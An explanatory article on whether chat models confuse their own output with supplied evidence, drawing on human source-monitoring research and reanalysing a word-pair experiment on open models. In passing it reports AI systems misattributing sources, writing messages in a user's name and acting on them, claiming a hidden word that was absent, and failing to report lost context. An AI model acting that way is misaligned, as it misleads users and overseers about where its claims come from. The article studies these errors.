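# Do Language Models Confuse Their Own Text with the Evidence They Were Given?

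## What it means to confuse one's own text with supplied evidence

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. Over a long conversation, a chat model reads a developer's instructions, a user's messages, documents, the results of tools such as web search, and a growing amount of its own text. Source confusion occurs when the model's later output treats text from one of these sources as if it came from another. The idea comes from psychology, where a source-monitoring error is a mistake about the origin of remembered information, such as taking an imagined event for a perceived one. Reality monitoring is the narrower skill of separating what a person perceived from what they imagined or produced. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, apply the term to chat models. They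 warn that a system unable to tell its own output from a user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user provided.

Self-generated content is text the model itself produced, including its answers, reasoning, summaries and notes, while supplied evidence is text it received from outside. Saying that a model "confuses" the two describes its output and implies nothing about experience or belief.

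### One sequence of tokens

Chat models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. From the second token of a reply on, the input therefore includes the model's own output. The formula has no separate term for who wrote each token, so the model can infer authorship only from the sequence.

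A model's earlier replies also return to it as input in later messages. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, tells developers that each request for text is independent and stateless. To continue a conversation, the developer's program adds the model's last reply to the history and sends it all again. OpenAI can also store the history on its own servers, but it still bills the earlier messages as input each time.

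All this has to fit in the context window. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, defines the window as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. The largest Claude windows hold a million tokens. Training data lies outside the window. What a model can recall from training without reading it in the context is called its parametric memory, after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

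Parametric memory has gaps and goes out of date, so many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. OpenAI describes one common method, which searches a database by meaning and returns chunks of text. The program that assembles the context and carries out the model's tool calls is called the harness.

Role tags separate the speakers in a conversation. *Chat templates*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many openly available models, explains that a developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. A template then turns the list into one sequence with special tokens at the boundaries. The tags can differ even between chat models built on the same base model. Of two built on Mistral-7B, one has tags for the start and end of each user message, while the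 other has a tag for each speaker. Using the wrong tags drastically reduces performance.

An invented conversation will serve as the example from here on. It begins with a system tag and a developer's instruction to help with questions of local history. A user tag and a question follow: "When did the Calder Street baths open, and who designed them?" The harness fetches a council leaflet and inserts it after a tool tag: "Edith Rowan designed the baths. The council restored them in 1988." After a tag that opens the assistant's turn, the model writes, "Edith Rowan designed the baths. They opened in 1931." An end mark closes the turn, another user tag opens the next, and the user asks for the wording of a plaque. When the model starts on the plaque, the leaflet, the question and the model's earlier answer are all in the same context as text of the same kind. The leaflet gives the architect's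 name, but the opening year appears only in the model's answer.

Hugging Face warns that if a developer leaves out the final tag, which opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model can continue either side of a conversation, and the tags steer it toward one.

Role tags, which the harness or the company's servers attach, also don't always name the true origin of a text. A developer can write the opening of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefill. The opening then has the assistant's tag although the model didn't generate it. Hugging Face recommends prefill for getting answers in a fixed format, and describes a way to prefill the model's reasoning as well. Tool results can also have the user's tag. In some of the examples in Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, a guide to the Gemini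 models, the result of a flight lookup has the role "user", though a field identifies it as a function's response. In another format on the same page, the same result has the role "tool". For some Claude models, Anthropic inserts running notes on how many tokens remain, which neither the user nor the developer wrote. A model that attributes a flight time to the user may therefore be following its tags correctly, so anyone who wants to count such cases as errors has to check the tags first.

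### Reasoning that disappears between turns

Many current models write at length before they answer. *Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how the model first outputs a chain of thought, meaning its reasoning in words, and then the final answer. The reasoning is meant to make the answer more accurate. A chain of thought is self-generated content like the model's other output, but many systems discard it after the turn.

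DeepSeek ignores the reasoning from earlier turns unless the model called a tool, in which case the developer must send that reasoning back in all later turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, describes a system that carries input and output over from step to step but discards the reasoning. vLLM, a program for running models, has a function that removes old reasoning for models using OpenAI's Harmony chat format, because those models are designed to have it removed after the final answer.

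Newer systems tend to keep the model's reasoning from earlier turns. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 can draw on reasoning from all turns by default, while earlier models get only the current turn's. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the same feature for GPT-6. Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onward and strips it for older Opus and Sonnet models. The small Haiku models changed later, and those up to and including Haiku 4.5 lose their earlier reasoning. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and the French company Mistral AI both tell developers to send the reasoning back with the rest of the reply, and Mistral adds that dropping it makes the model perform worse.

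Even where a model's earlier reasoning is kept by default, whether it stays in the conversation depends on circumstances the user never sees. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a model can read the reasoning of only some other models. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so the system silently leaves it out if a conversation moves from Fable to Opus. An automatic router can make this switch without the developer's code doing anything. Moving the conversation to another account can also cause reasoning to be left out.

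A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggests how a model behaves when its earlier reasoning is missing. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. From March 26 to April 10, 2026, the bug instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and didn't report that anything was missing. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

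In the example of the baths, suppose the model reasoned that the leaflet gives no opening date, but many public baths date from around 1930, so 1931 is a fair guess. If the system deletes that reasoning, the statement "They opened in 1931" remains, with no sign that the year was a guess. If the user then asks where the year came from, the model can't check the deleted reasoning. It can only write an explanation that fits the text it still has, and it could plausibly but wrongly say that the year came from the leaflet.

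Hangman shows the problem in a simple form, because the host has to remember a word the other player can't see. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which GPT-5.1 announces that it is thinking of a secret five-letter word and rules out the letter A. When the user asks for complete honesty, it replies that it has no word and that its talk of thinking of one was role-play. Both statements are generated text, so the second doesn't settle whether the first was true. If the model had picked a word in its chain of thought and the system had then deleted the chain, the visible conversation could look exactly the same. The reply is good evidence that no word was available when the model wrote it, but much weaker evidence that there was none when the game began.

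Supplied evidence can also disappear from the conversation. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes settings that clear the oldest tool results once a conversation grows past a chosen size, leaving placeholder text so that Claude can tell something is missing. For long conversations, Anthropic also recommends compaction, which replaces earlier parts with an automatic summary. After either step, the only record of the leaflet still in the conversation may be the model's own account of it.

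How far the comparison with human memory holds depends on whether the model still has the original text in its context. A person asked where an idea came from has to judge from a fading memory, but a model usually has the exact words, with labels, so a wrong answer is closer to misreading than to forgetting. If the harness has cut or summarised the context, the model's position is more like a person's. Researchers testing source monitoring in models need to establish which of these two situations their test created.

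### Three errors and their reverse

The model has guessed 1931, and the user now wants a plaque. Three different things can go wrong.

In its next reply the model may write, "You told me the baths opened in 1931," even though the user never said this. This error is misattributed authorship, which means naming the wrong author for a piece of text. Anyone with the full conversation can detect it by scrolling up. In a more drastic form, reported in deployed systems, a model writes a message in the user's name and then acts on it.

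Or the model may write, "As I said earlier, the baths opened in 1931, so the plaque should announce the centenary in 2031." The model correctly attributes the date to itself, but it now treats a guess as a premise, with nothing new to support it. This is undue weight on the model's own text. It is harder to establish than a mistake about authorship, because relying on earlier work is often sensible, as when the model has already worked out a long sum. The weight is undue only when it exceeds what the earlier statement warranted, so an experiment needs a comparison, such as how the model treats the same date when a user supplies it, or whether it gives up the date when it receives a better document.

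The third possibility is that the model replies, "According to the council leaflet, the baths opened in 1931," when the leaflet contains no opening date. If the year came from parametric memory, perhaps from a local history page in the training data, the model has presented something it recalled as something it read. If the model made the year up, the citation is just as false, but nothing was recalled. The output alone doesn't show which happened. The error is subtler when the leaflet does give 1931 on its second page, but the model would have written 1931 without it. The leaflet then supports the answer, but the citation still misdescribes how the model produced it. To detect this, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing the year in the leaflet and checking whether the answer changes with it.

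One of these errors can cause another. Ranjan and colleagues warn that a model can fail to recognise its own output and therefore treat a mistake in it as fact. That may well happen, but the plaque with the centenary shows that a model can also rely on its guess while naming itself as the author. It could equally attribute the guess to the user by mistake and then check it. Better recognition of authorship would therefore not necessarily cure a model's overconfidence in its own words, and evidence about one of these abilities doesn't carry over to the other.

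There is also a reverse error, in which the model claims the user's idea as its own. For example, a user might say that the baths were perhaps the first in the county with heated water, and three turns later the model writes, "My research indicates that these were the county's first heated baths." Unlike the other three errors, this one does harm by making the user's guess look independently confirmed, as if the claim had two sources instead of one. People make this mistake too. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) cites studies of code repositories in which programmers often mistook snippets they had copied for their own work.

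### True statements with the wrong source

Hallucination is the usual word for false output from a language model. Ranjan and colleagues use it for outputs that don't correspond to verifiable external states, and describe such outputs as adjacent to failures of reality monitoring. Hallucinations and reality-monitoring failures overlap, since "you told me" is a false claim if the user said no such thing. But a model can also attribute a true statement to the wrong source, or correctly attribute a false statement to the user who made it.

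Suppose the baths opened in 1934. A model that writes "1931 was my own guess, and I haven't confirmed it" gives the wrong year but correctly identifies its source, so the user knows to look further. A model that accurately reports a misprint from the leaflet also identifies its source correctly. Now suppose the baths did open in 1931. The sentence "According to the council leaflet, the baths opened in 1931" then gives the right date but misstates where it came from. A fact-checker who compares the plaque with the town records will confirm the date and miss the false attribution.

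A false account of a claim's source still does harm, because people use sources to decide how much to check a claim. A user who reads that the date comes from the leaflet has a reason to stop checking, and one who reads "you told me" may assume they had a good reason for saying it. A model that attaches such labels to its guesses will sometimes guess correctly, and a test that scores only whether its answers are true will count each of those cases as a success.

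## How people mistake imagined events for perceived ones

A person who remembers that the Calder Street baths opened in 1931 may have read the year, heard it or guessed it, and often can't tell which from the memory alone. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out an account of reality monitoring, which is how people tell memories of perceived events from memories of imagined ones. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) described the broader source-monitoring framework, which also covers confusion between two outside sources, such as two friends who might have told the same joke.

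### How people infer where a memory came from

According to the framework, people infer a memory's source from its contents, because memories are not labelled with their source. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) lists several kinds of clue: the time and place of the event, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the reasoning or effort behind a thought. On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events have more traces of mental work. For example, someone who recalls the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

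These are only averages. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, point out that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. A rule such as "vivid memories are real" is therefore usually right but occasionally wrong, and the framework explains correct and mistaken judgments by the same process. It also predicts more errors when two sources resemble each other. In one experiment that Garrison and colleagues describe, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to later claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice.

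People make most of these judgments quickly, without deliberating. They can also check more slowly, by retrieving further memories or reasoning about what could have happened. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. People tend to make the slower check when a mistake would have serious consequences.

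The absence of a memory can also mislead people. Many believe they would remember having thought of something themselves, so when a word seems familiar and they don't remember making an effort to produce it, they conclude that it came from someone else. Johnson, Raye and two colleagues named this the "it had to be you" effect in 1981.

### Words people read and words they made up

An experimenter can count such errors only if the true source of every item is known, which word pairs make possible. Garrison and colleagues tested 45 adults on 288 familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". In some trials the participants saw or heard the whole pair. In others they got "Laurel and …" and supplied the second word. In both cases they then said the full pair aloud or in their heads. After each block of 24 pairs, they were given the first words again, mixed with 12 new ones, and said whether they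 had perceived the missing partner, imagined it, or never encountered the pair.

The participants recognised their own words better than the ones the experimenter supplied (89.8% against 82.8%, corrected for false recognition). Psychologists call this advantage the generation effect. But people can recognise a word without knowing where it came from. Participants were worse at identifying their own words as imagined when they had heard the pairs than when they had seen them on a screen. Inner speech is more like a voice than like print, so the framework predicts this result. Speaking the pairs aloud improved source judgments, even though participants spoke both kinds of pair.

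Taking part in a conversation also seems to help people remember who said what. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had pairs of students take turns coming up with single words and saying them. The speakers later identified who had said each word more accurately than people who had only listened, presumably because speakers could remember thinking of their own words.

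Garrison and colleagues also found an externalising bias, a tendency to judge self-generated items as coming from outside. Source errors, in which participants called an imagined word perceived or a perceived word imagined, made up a larger share of all errors on imagined words than on perceived words. Those errors include failures to recognise the word, so the shares can differ even when people confuse the sources equally often in each direction. Suppose people mistake 10 imagined words for perceived ones and 10 perceived words for imagined ones, but fail to recognise 10 of the imagined words and 17 of the perceived ones. Source errors then make up 50% of the errors on imagined words and 37% of those on perceived words.

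Answers about new words avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. In *Reality monitoring and psychotic hallucinations* (Bentall, Baker and Havers, 1991), healthy adults wrongly attributed 22% of new words to the experimenter and only 3% to themselves. We would expect this pattern if people believe they would remember their own contributions.

### Memories of things that never happened

In a word-pair task, the experimenter tells people when to imagine something, but people also add material without being told to. After hearing *thread*, *haystack*, *sharp* and related words, many people remember hearing *needle*, which was not on the list. James Deese reported the effect in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method in 1995 with lists such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*, which all relate to *sleep*. In their first experiment, people recalled the missing word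 for 40% of the lists. With a larger set of lists, people recalled it for 55%, and on a later recognition test they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard.

Johnson and Mitchell explain the error as a failure of reality monitoring, in which people think of *needle* while listening and later mistake the thought for a word on the list. But the experiment doesn't show that they thought of it. A word that fits the theme so closely might feel familiar at the test even if it never came to mind before. The word-pair task is better evidence here because the experimenter knows that the participant produced the word.

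People can also mistake their own inferences for things they heard. Johnson and Mitchell describe a 1973 study in which people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor. Many later remembered hearing that he broke it, which was a reasonable guess, much like the year 1931 for the baths.

Repeatedly imagining an event can make people think it happened more often than it did, or that it happened when it did not. In *Are there developmental differences in reality-monitoring?*, Johnson, Raye and colleagues (1979) showed pictures of familiar objects to children aged 8, 10 and 12 and to college students. Participants saw each picture one, two or three times, and in between they imagined it zero, one or three times. Imagining a picture raised their estimates of how often they had seen it.

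Maryanne Garry and colleagues extended the idea to childhood memories in 1996 and called the effect imagination inflation. Their participants rated how likely it was that various events had happened to them as children, and two weeks later imagined some of these events and rated them again. Of those who imagined breaking a window with their hand, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who didn't imagine it. Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy objected in 2001 that extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle the second time people give them, whether or not they have imagined the event. The 12% gives a rough idea of how much ratings rise without imagination. The picture study is also easier to interpret, since its experimenters knew exactly how often each picture had appeared, while Garry's team couldn't check whether participants had broken a window.

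Psychologists call the reverse error, taking someone else's idea for one's own, cryptomnesia or unconscious plagiarism. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups of four take turns naming members of a category. Each person then tried to recall their own contributions and to add new ones that nobody had mentioned. Between 3% and 9% of the answers were other people's, although the instructions told participants to avoid them. Listing a borrowed word among one's own contributions is a source error in the strict sense, because the person recognises the word but attributes it to the wrong person. Someone who offers a borrowed word as new has not recognised it at all.

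### Why accuracy can mislead

A person with a strong externalising bias will do well on items that really came from outside, however poorly they can tell the sources apart. Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first used to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, separates the two. It needs two proportions. Let H be the share of external items that a person calls external, and F the share of self-generated items that the person also calls external. Then

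d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.83) ≈ 0.95 and z(0.97) ≈ 1.88. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well a person tells the two sources apart, and is zero when they can't. The criterion, c, shows which answer a person favours when unsure. With H and F defined this way, a negative c means the person leans toward answering "external".

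Suppose three people each read 100 words and make up another 100, then say for every word whether they read it.

| | Read words called "read" | Own words called "read" | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 83 | 17 | 83% | 1.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 97 | 50 | 73.5% | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Chloe | 97 | 97 | 50% | 0 | −1.9 |

Anna and Ben tell the sources apart equally well, but Ben says "read" whenever he is in doubt. This habit lowers his accuracy on his own words to 50%, which can be mistaken for a memory problem. Ben and Chloe both get 97% of the read words right, but Chloe can't tell the sources apart at all. If 90% of the test words had been read, Chloe would score about 88% overall and beat Anna.

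The formulas assume that the evidence for each source follows a bell curve, with the same spread for both. They don't work when a proportion is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, so researchers have to adjust those proportions first. When a test allows a third answer, "new", researchers must also decide how to treat items the person didn't recognise.

### Hallucination and errors about one's own words

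Some psychologists explain hallucinated voices as a failure of reality monitoring, in which a person mistakes their own inner speech for someone else's. If that is right, people who hear voices should also misidentify the source of their own words more often in memory tests.

Bentall and colleagues tested 22 patients with schizophrenia who were hearing voices, 16 patients with delusions who had never hallucinated, and 22 healthy adults. Participants answered clues, some hard ("a fruit beginning with T") and some easy (a type of dwelling beginning with H), and repeated other answers that the experimenter supplied. A week later they heard all the answers again, mixed with new words, and said which were their own, which the experimenter had given and which were new. The hallucinating patients credited 26% of their own hard answers to the experimenter, compared with 10% for the other patients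 and 8% for the healthy group. For easy answers the figures were 31%, 26% and 26%, and the groups did not differ significantly.

Bentall and colleagues interpreted this as a bias. The two patient groups had similar overall accuracy, so the hallucinating patients seemed to differ in the direction of their errors and not in their ability. Two earlier experiments on detecting sounds, by Bentall and Peter Slade, support that reading. People who hallucinated were more inclined to report a sound but no worse at telling when there was one.

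The averages in the 1991 paper fit a bias less neatly. Excluding words that participants called new, the hallucinating patients had a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.3 on the hard items, compared with 2.2 and roughly zero for the other patients. On the easy items, the hallucinating patients again had a lower d′, about 0.5 compared with 1.0, but the other patients leaned further toward attributing words to the experimenter. Overall accuracy was similar partly because the other patients more often called old words new. Calculations from group averages are rough, but these suggest that the hallucinating patients also had more trouble telling the sources apart.

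People can make errors about the source of a memory even when their recognition is intact. *Clinical and Neurocognitive Aspects of Source Monitoring Errors in Schizophrenia* (Vinogradov, Willis-Shore and colleagues, 1997) compared 26 patients with schizophrenia, who had taken no medication for a week, with 21 healthy adults. Participants read 40 sentences aloud. Half were complete, such as "The boy threw the ball", and half ended in a blank that participants filled with a word of their own. About two hours later, the patients recognised the old words as well as the healthy group did, but they made more errors about which words they had produced themselves and credited more words to the experimenter. Eleven patients repeated the test about two years later, while on medication, and showed a similar pattern of errors.

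Lower IQ explained part of the difference. The 20 patients whose IQs fell in the healthy group's range no longer had a significantly stronger tendency than the healthy group to credit the experimenter, but they still made more errors about self-generated words. These errors were not associated with the patients' hallucinations or other positive symptoms.

The wider literature gives some support for a link between hallucinations and errors in reality monitoring, the ability to tell imagined events from perceived ones. Simons, Garrison and Johnson, in *Brain mechanisms of reality monitoring*, surveyed 20 studies with a total of 700 patients with schizophrenia, and 19 of the studies found impaired reality monitoring. In four of those 19, patients recognized the items normally. Five studies compared the direction of errors in patients with and without hallucinations, and all five found that the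 hallucinating patients more often mistook items they had generated themselves for external ones.

One study found the same bias in healthy people who are prone to hallucinate, but two later studies found neither the bias nor any impairment. Simons and colleagues note that older adults and some people with autism do worse at reality monitoring but don't appear to hallucinate. They suggest that poor reality monitoring may contribute to hallucinations but not be enough to cause them without a second factor, such as unusually strong spontaneous activity in the brain's sensory areas.

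### Remembering which ideas came from a chatbot

In most of these experiments the other source was a person or a list, but in *The AI Memory Gap* it was a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini. In this preregistered study (the researchers published their plan in advance), 184 people each came up with 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used the chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones and said whether the idea and the wording had been their own or had come with AI support.

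Participants correctly identified the source of 65.8% of the ideas and 72.8% of the sentences. Accuracy about the ideas depended heavily on who had written the sentence:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea's source correct |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

Participants scored 37.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they can't simply have forgotten where these ideas came from. They more often claimed them as their own. The test probably encouraged this, because it showed only the sentences and not the original ideas, and 58.2% of participants mentioned using writing style as a clue. Someone who recognised their own style in a sentence could easily infer that the idea was theirs too. The source-monitoring framework predicts this kind of error,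 in which people are misled by a clue that is often reliable.

The researchers also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that participants truly remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When participants didn't remember, they tended to claim ideas as their own but credit sentences to the AI, which is an externalising bias. The direction of the bias can therefore change with the material, even within one experiment. Participants also overestimated how well they had done, by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

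### What carries over to a language model

Fading memory can't explain a model's errors about source while the exact words and their role tags are still in its context. Its correct answers need a different explanation too. When Ranjan and colleagues gave models a word-pair task and asked about each word immediately, every model identified all of its own words, which the researchers attributed to the words still being in the context.

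The clues that people use have only loose counterparts in a model. The closest a model has to a trace of mental effort is a saved chain of thought. The human findings are most relevant once the system has deleted that reasoning or replaced the original messages with a summary. They suggest that a model should make more mistakes when its own text resembles the supplied text, but only experiments on models can show whether this is true.

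An externalising bias in people is no reason to expect one in models, because the bias in people depends on what they believe about their own memories and can reverse when the task changes. The clinical findings apply even less to models. Using the word "hallucinate" both for a patient hearing a voice and for a model producing a false statement is no evidence that the two have the same cause.

The methods used to study people transfer to language models more easily than the explanations do. A model that answers "the user wrote it" to every question would get all of the user's words right, just as Chloe did with the words she had read. A test can detect this only if it includes the model's own words as well as supplied ones, and reports how often the model mistakes each for the other. New words are also useful because they show which source a model names when neither is correct.

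## Memory tests given to language models

The word-pair task needs few changes for a chat model. Ranjan and colleagues gave it to four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and to Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, all of which anyone can download and run. In half of the trials, the user's message contained a complete pair, and the model had to repeat the second word. In the other half, it contained one word and a blank for the model to fill in. psychscanner's *Reality Monitoring Task with Feedback*, a tutorial for the software that ran the study, gives "sugar, sweet" as a complete pair and "sandpaper" as a word with a blank. The model also rated how closely the words were related, judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied in the task) or "internal" (imagined by the model), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

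In both cases, the model writes the second word in its own turn. The cases differ in the user's message just before, which contains either the same word or a blank. While that message is still in the context, the model can get the right answer from it.

### Questions asked at once

In the first experiment, the question about the source came straight after the word. The model gave all four answers either in one reply or one at a time over four turns. Each model judged 144 supplied words and 144 of its own in each arrangement, and all six models identified all of their own words.

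Results for supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, identified 94.4% of them in the single reply and all of them over four turns. The smallest Gemma, which has 12 billion, identified only 47.9% over four turns. It therefore answered "internal" for about three-quarters of all words, which makes its perfect score on its own words less impressive. Ben had the opposite habit of saying "read" whenever he was in doubt.

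Some errors arose because the model miscopied the supplied word before judging its source, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. If the user supplies "sweet" and the model writes "candy" and labels it "internal", the label fairly describes the word it wrote, but the test counts the answer as wrong. When the task was done in a single reply, the smallest Gemma model miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words but correctly identified the source of all 53 that it copied correctly. Spreading the task over four turns cut its copying failures to 10.4%, but it then identified the source of only 53.5% of the correctly copied words, and the rest were real source errors.

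Across the six language models, failing to copy a word correctly was the strongest predictor of naming the wrong source for it. For words copied correctly, the researchers' statistical model predicted source accuracy between 90.9% and 99.7% in the five language models for which it gave reliable estimates.

### Questions asked after the whole list

In the second experiment, the model completed 10 or 20 word pairs and then answered 10 or 20 questions about them in the same conversation. Each question repeated only the first word of a pair, such as "sandpaper", and asked where the second word had come from. The researchers call the gap between a pair and its question a delay, though it consisted of more text rather than more time. They ran 200 conversations for each combination of model, list length and feedback.

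Without feedback, the models identified 76.34% of the supplied words and 38.46% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues read this as an advantage for supplied words, which they say the source-monitoring framework predicts. But a model biased toward answering "external" would produce the same pattern.

Signal detection theory can separate the two explanations. Ranjan and colleagues don't report a d′ for all six models pooled together, but it can be calculated from their two averages. The share of supplied words called external, H, is 0.7634. The share of self-generated words called external, F, is 1 − 0.3846 = 0.6154. Then

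d′ = z(0.7634) − z(0.6154) ≈ 0.717 − 0.293 ≈ 0.42

c = −½ [z(0.7634) + z(0.6154)] ≈ −½ (0.717 + 0.293) ≈ −0.51

The negative criterion shows a bias toward "external". Ranjan and colleagues treat the model's own words as the signal, so the same bias has a positive sign in their figures. A d′ of 0.42 is low, equivalent to being right about 58% of the time with no bias.

The models also differed widely, which the pooled figure does not show. Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ for each conversation separately and found that most models averaged close to zero, while Llama 3.3 averaged 2.01 on the short list and 1.62 on the long one. The 2.01 understates how well Llama did, because a short conversation tests only five words of each kind, and a perfect score is therefore only about 2.8 after the standard adjustment for proportions of 0 and 1.

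The bias is most extreme in one of the larger Gemma models, a version trained to run at lower numerical precision. In 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback, it labeled all of its own words external, much as Chloe said "read" to nearly everything.

For most of these models, then, the "advantage" for supplied words and the poor score on their own words both reflect an externalising bias, a tendency to answer that a word was supplied. Neither is strong evidence of how well a model remembers. The comparison with humans is also limited, because people given similar pairs show this bias too but still tell the sources apart well above chance.

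The wording of the question may have contributed to the bias. The instructions defined "internal" as a word "imagined by you", and a chat model trained to deny having an imagination might avoid that answer even when it can find the blank in the transcript. Ranjan and colleagues swapped the order of the two options, which made almost no difference to accuracy, but they didn't change the wording. Asking whether the second word had been blank would show whether the models had trouble with finding the pair or with the label. Including new words would have given a separate check on the bias, but the test had none.

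Ranjan and colleagues also suggest that the number of parameters a model uses for each token matters more than its total. Llama 4 has the most parameters of the six models but uses only some of them for each token, and it did about as well as the smaller models. Their explanation remains a guess, because the study included only one model of this type, and it differs from Llama 3.3 in many other ways.

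### Corrections changed the answers more than the ability

In half of the conversations, each new message began by telling the model whether its previous answer had been correct. During the test, the message also named the right source. In these conversations, the gap between the two kinds of word almost disappeared. The last two columns of the table are again calculated from the averages.

| | Supplied words called "external" | Own words called "external" | d′ | c |
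|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 61.5% | 0.42 | −0.51 |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 43.3% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

With feedback, accuracy on the models' own words rose from 38% to 57%, but accuracy on supplied words fell by about as much, and overall accuracy stayed at 57%. On average, feedback removed the models' preference for answering "external" without making them better at telling the sources apart. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the corrections did more than shift the criterion, but the pooled figures don't support that.

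Individual models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3's d′ on the short list improved from 2.01 to 2.28. The smallest Gemma's d′ fell to −0.95, which means it tended to call supplied words internal and its own words external. Guessing would give a score near zero, so these reversals were systematic.

The order of the questions might explain the reversal. In psychscanner's example of the short list, the correct source differs from the previous question's seven times out of nine. A model that ignored the word pairs and repeated the source named in the last correction would get those seven wrong. Ranjan and colleagues describe the order as randomised and don't examine this possibility. Comparing each answer with the correction just before it would be an easy way to check.

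Feedback also made copying worse, multiplying the odds of a copying failure by 3.7 on the short list, with a stronger effect on the long one. But copying failures no longer explained the source errors. Without feedback, the models identified the source of 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly, well below the level in the first experiment, and 67.9% of those they had miscopied.

### Confidence stopped tracking accuracy

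A model that is often wrong about sources could still be useful if it were less confident when wrong. In the first experiment, confidence was higher on average for correct answers. In the second, the average confidence of right and wrong answers within a conversation differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale, because two small effects cancelled out. Correct answers got slightly more confidence than wrong ones without feedback and slightly less with it. Confidence depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was right.

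Llama 3.3 told the sources apart best when given the short list with feedback, but its confidence there was worse than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 34% of the time, counting ties as half.

Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low figure to a difference in confidence between the two kinds of word. If a model is more confident about one kind and makes most of its mistakes there, its confidence will look misleading overall, even if it is informative within each kind. For supplied words alone, Llama's confidence became a better guide under feedback. But a developer who set one confidence threshold for all of Llama's source judgments would still be misled.

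### Whether the word pairs were still in the context

The low scores in the second experiment could mean that the models misread text that was in their context, or that the software had already cut the word pairs from it.

Ranjan and colleagues ran the models through Ollama, a program for running models locally, and left the context length at its default. Ollama's list of common questions gives that default as 4,096 tokens, but Ollama's *Context length* gives about 4,000, 32,000 or 256,000, depending on the graphics processor's memory. The study's setting therefore depends on the version and the hardware. It was probably at least 4,096, because the release notes copied in NewReleases' *rjmalagon/ollama-linux-amd-apu v0.6.7* show that support for Llama 4 arrived with an increase to that size.

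According to faun.dev's *Silent Truncation*, when a conversation outgrows the context window, Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error message, keeps the system's instructions where it can, and runs the model on the rest. In this task, the oldest messages are the word pairs.

By a rough estimate from the published prompts, a pair and its reply take about 60 tokens without feedback, and a question and its answer take about 40. The long version therefore comes to around 3,000 tokens with the instructions, which would fit within Ollama's smallest default limit of 4,096. Feedback adds 100 tokens or more to each message, which brings the short version close to that limit and the long one to more than 6,000 tokens. With that limit, Ollama would have started dropping word pairs at about the time the questions began.

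These estimates assume that the conversation contains only one set of instructions at a time. *Reality Monitoring Task*, another psychscanner tutorial, supports this assumption by stating that each trial's instructions override the previous ones. If old instructions had stayed in the history, even the conversations without feedback might have been too long.

Cutting text to fit the window would matter most in the long conversations with feedback. Once a pair has been cut, the model can only guess its source, so a low d′ would reflect missing text rather than confusion about authorship. But cutting probably can't explain the main result, the 38% and 76% without feedback, because those conversations should have fit in the window. It also can't easily explain the extra copying failures, because the word to be copied was always in the latest message. Repeating the experiment with a larger window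 would show whether cutting affected the results.

A single run of a newer model shows that a language model can do the task. In psychscanner's tutorial, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers, took the short version with feedback and a context window of 131,072 tokens. It identified all ten sources correctly, with maximum confidence each time. A model that guessed would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. This run differed from earlier ones in the model, the window and the use of reasoning, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

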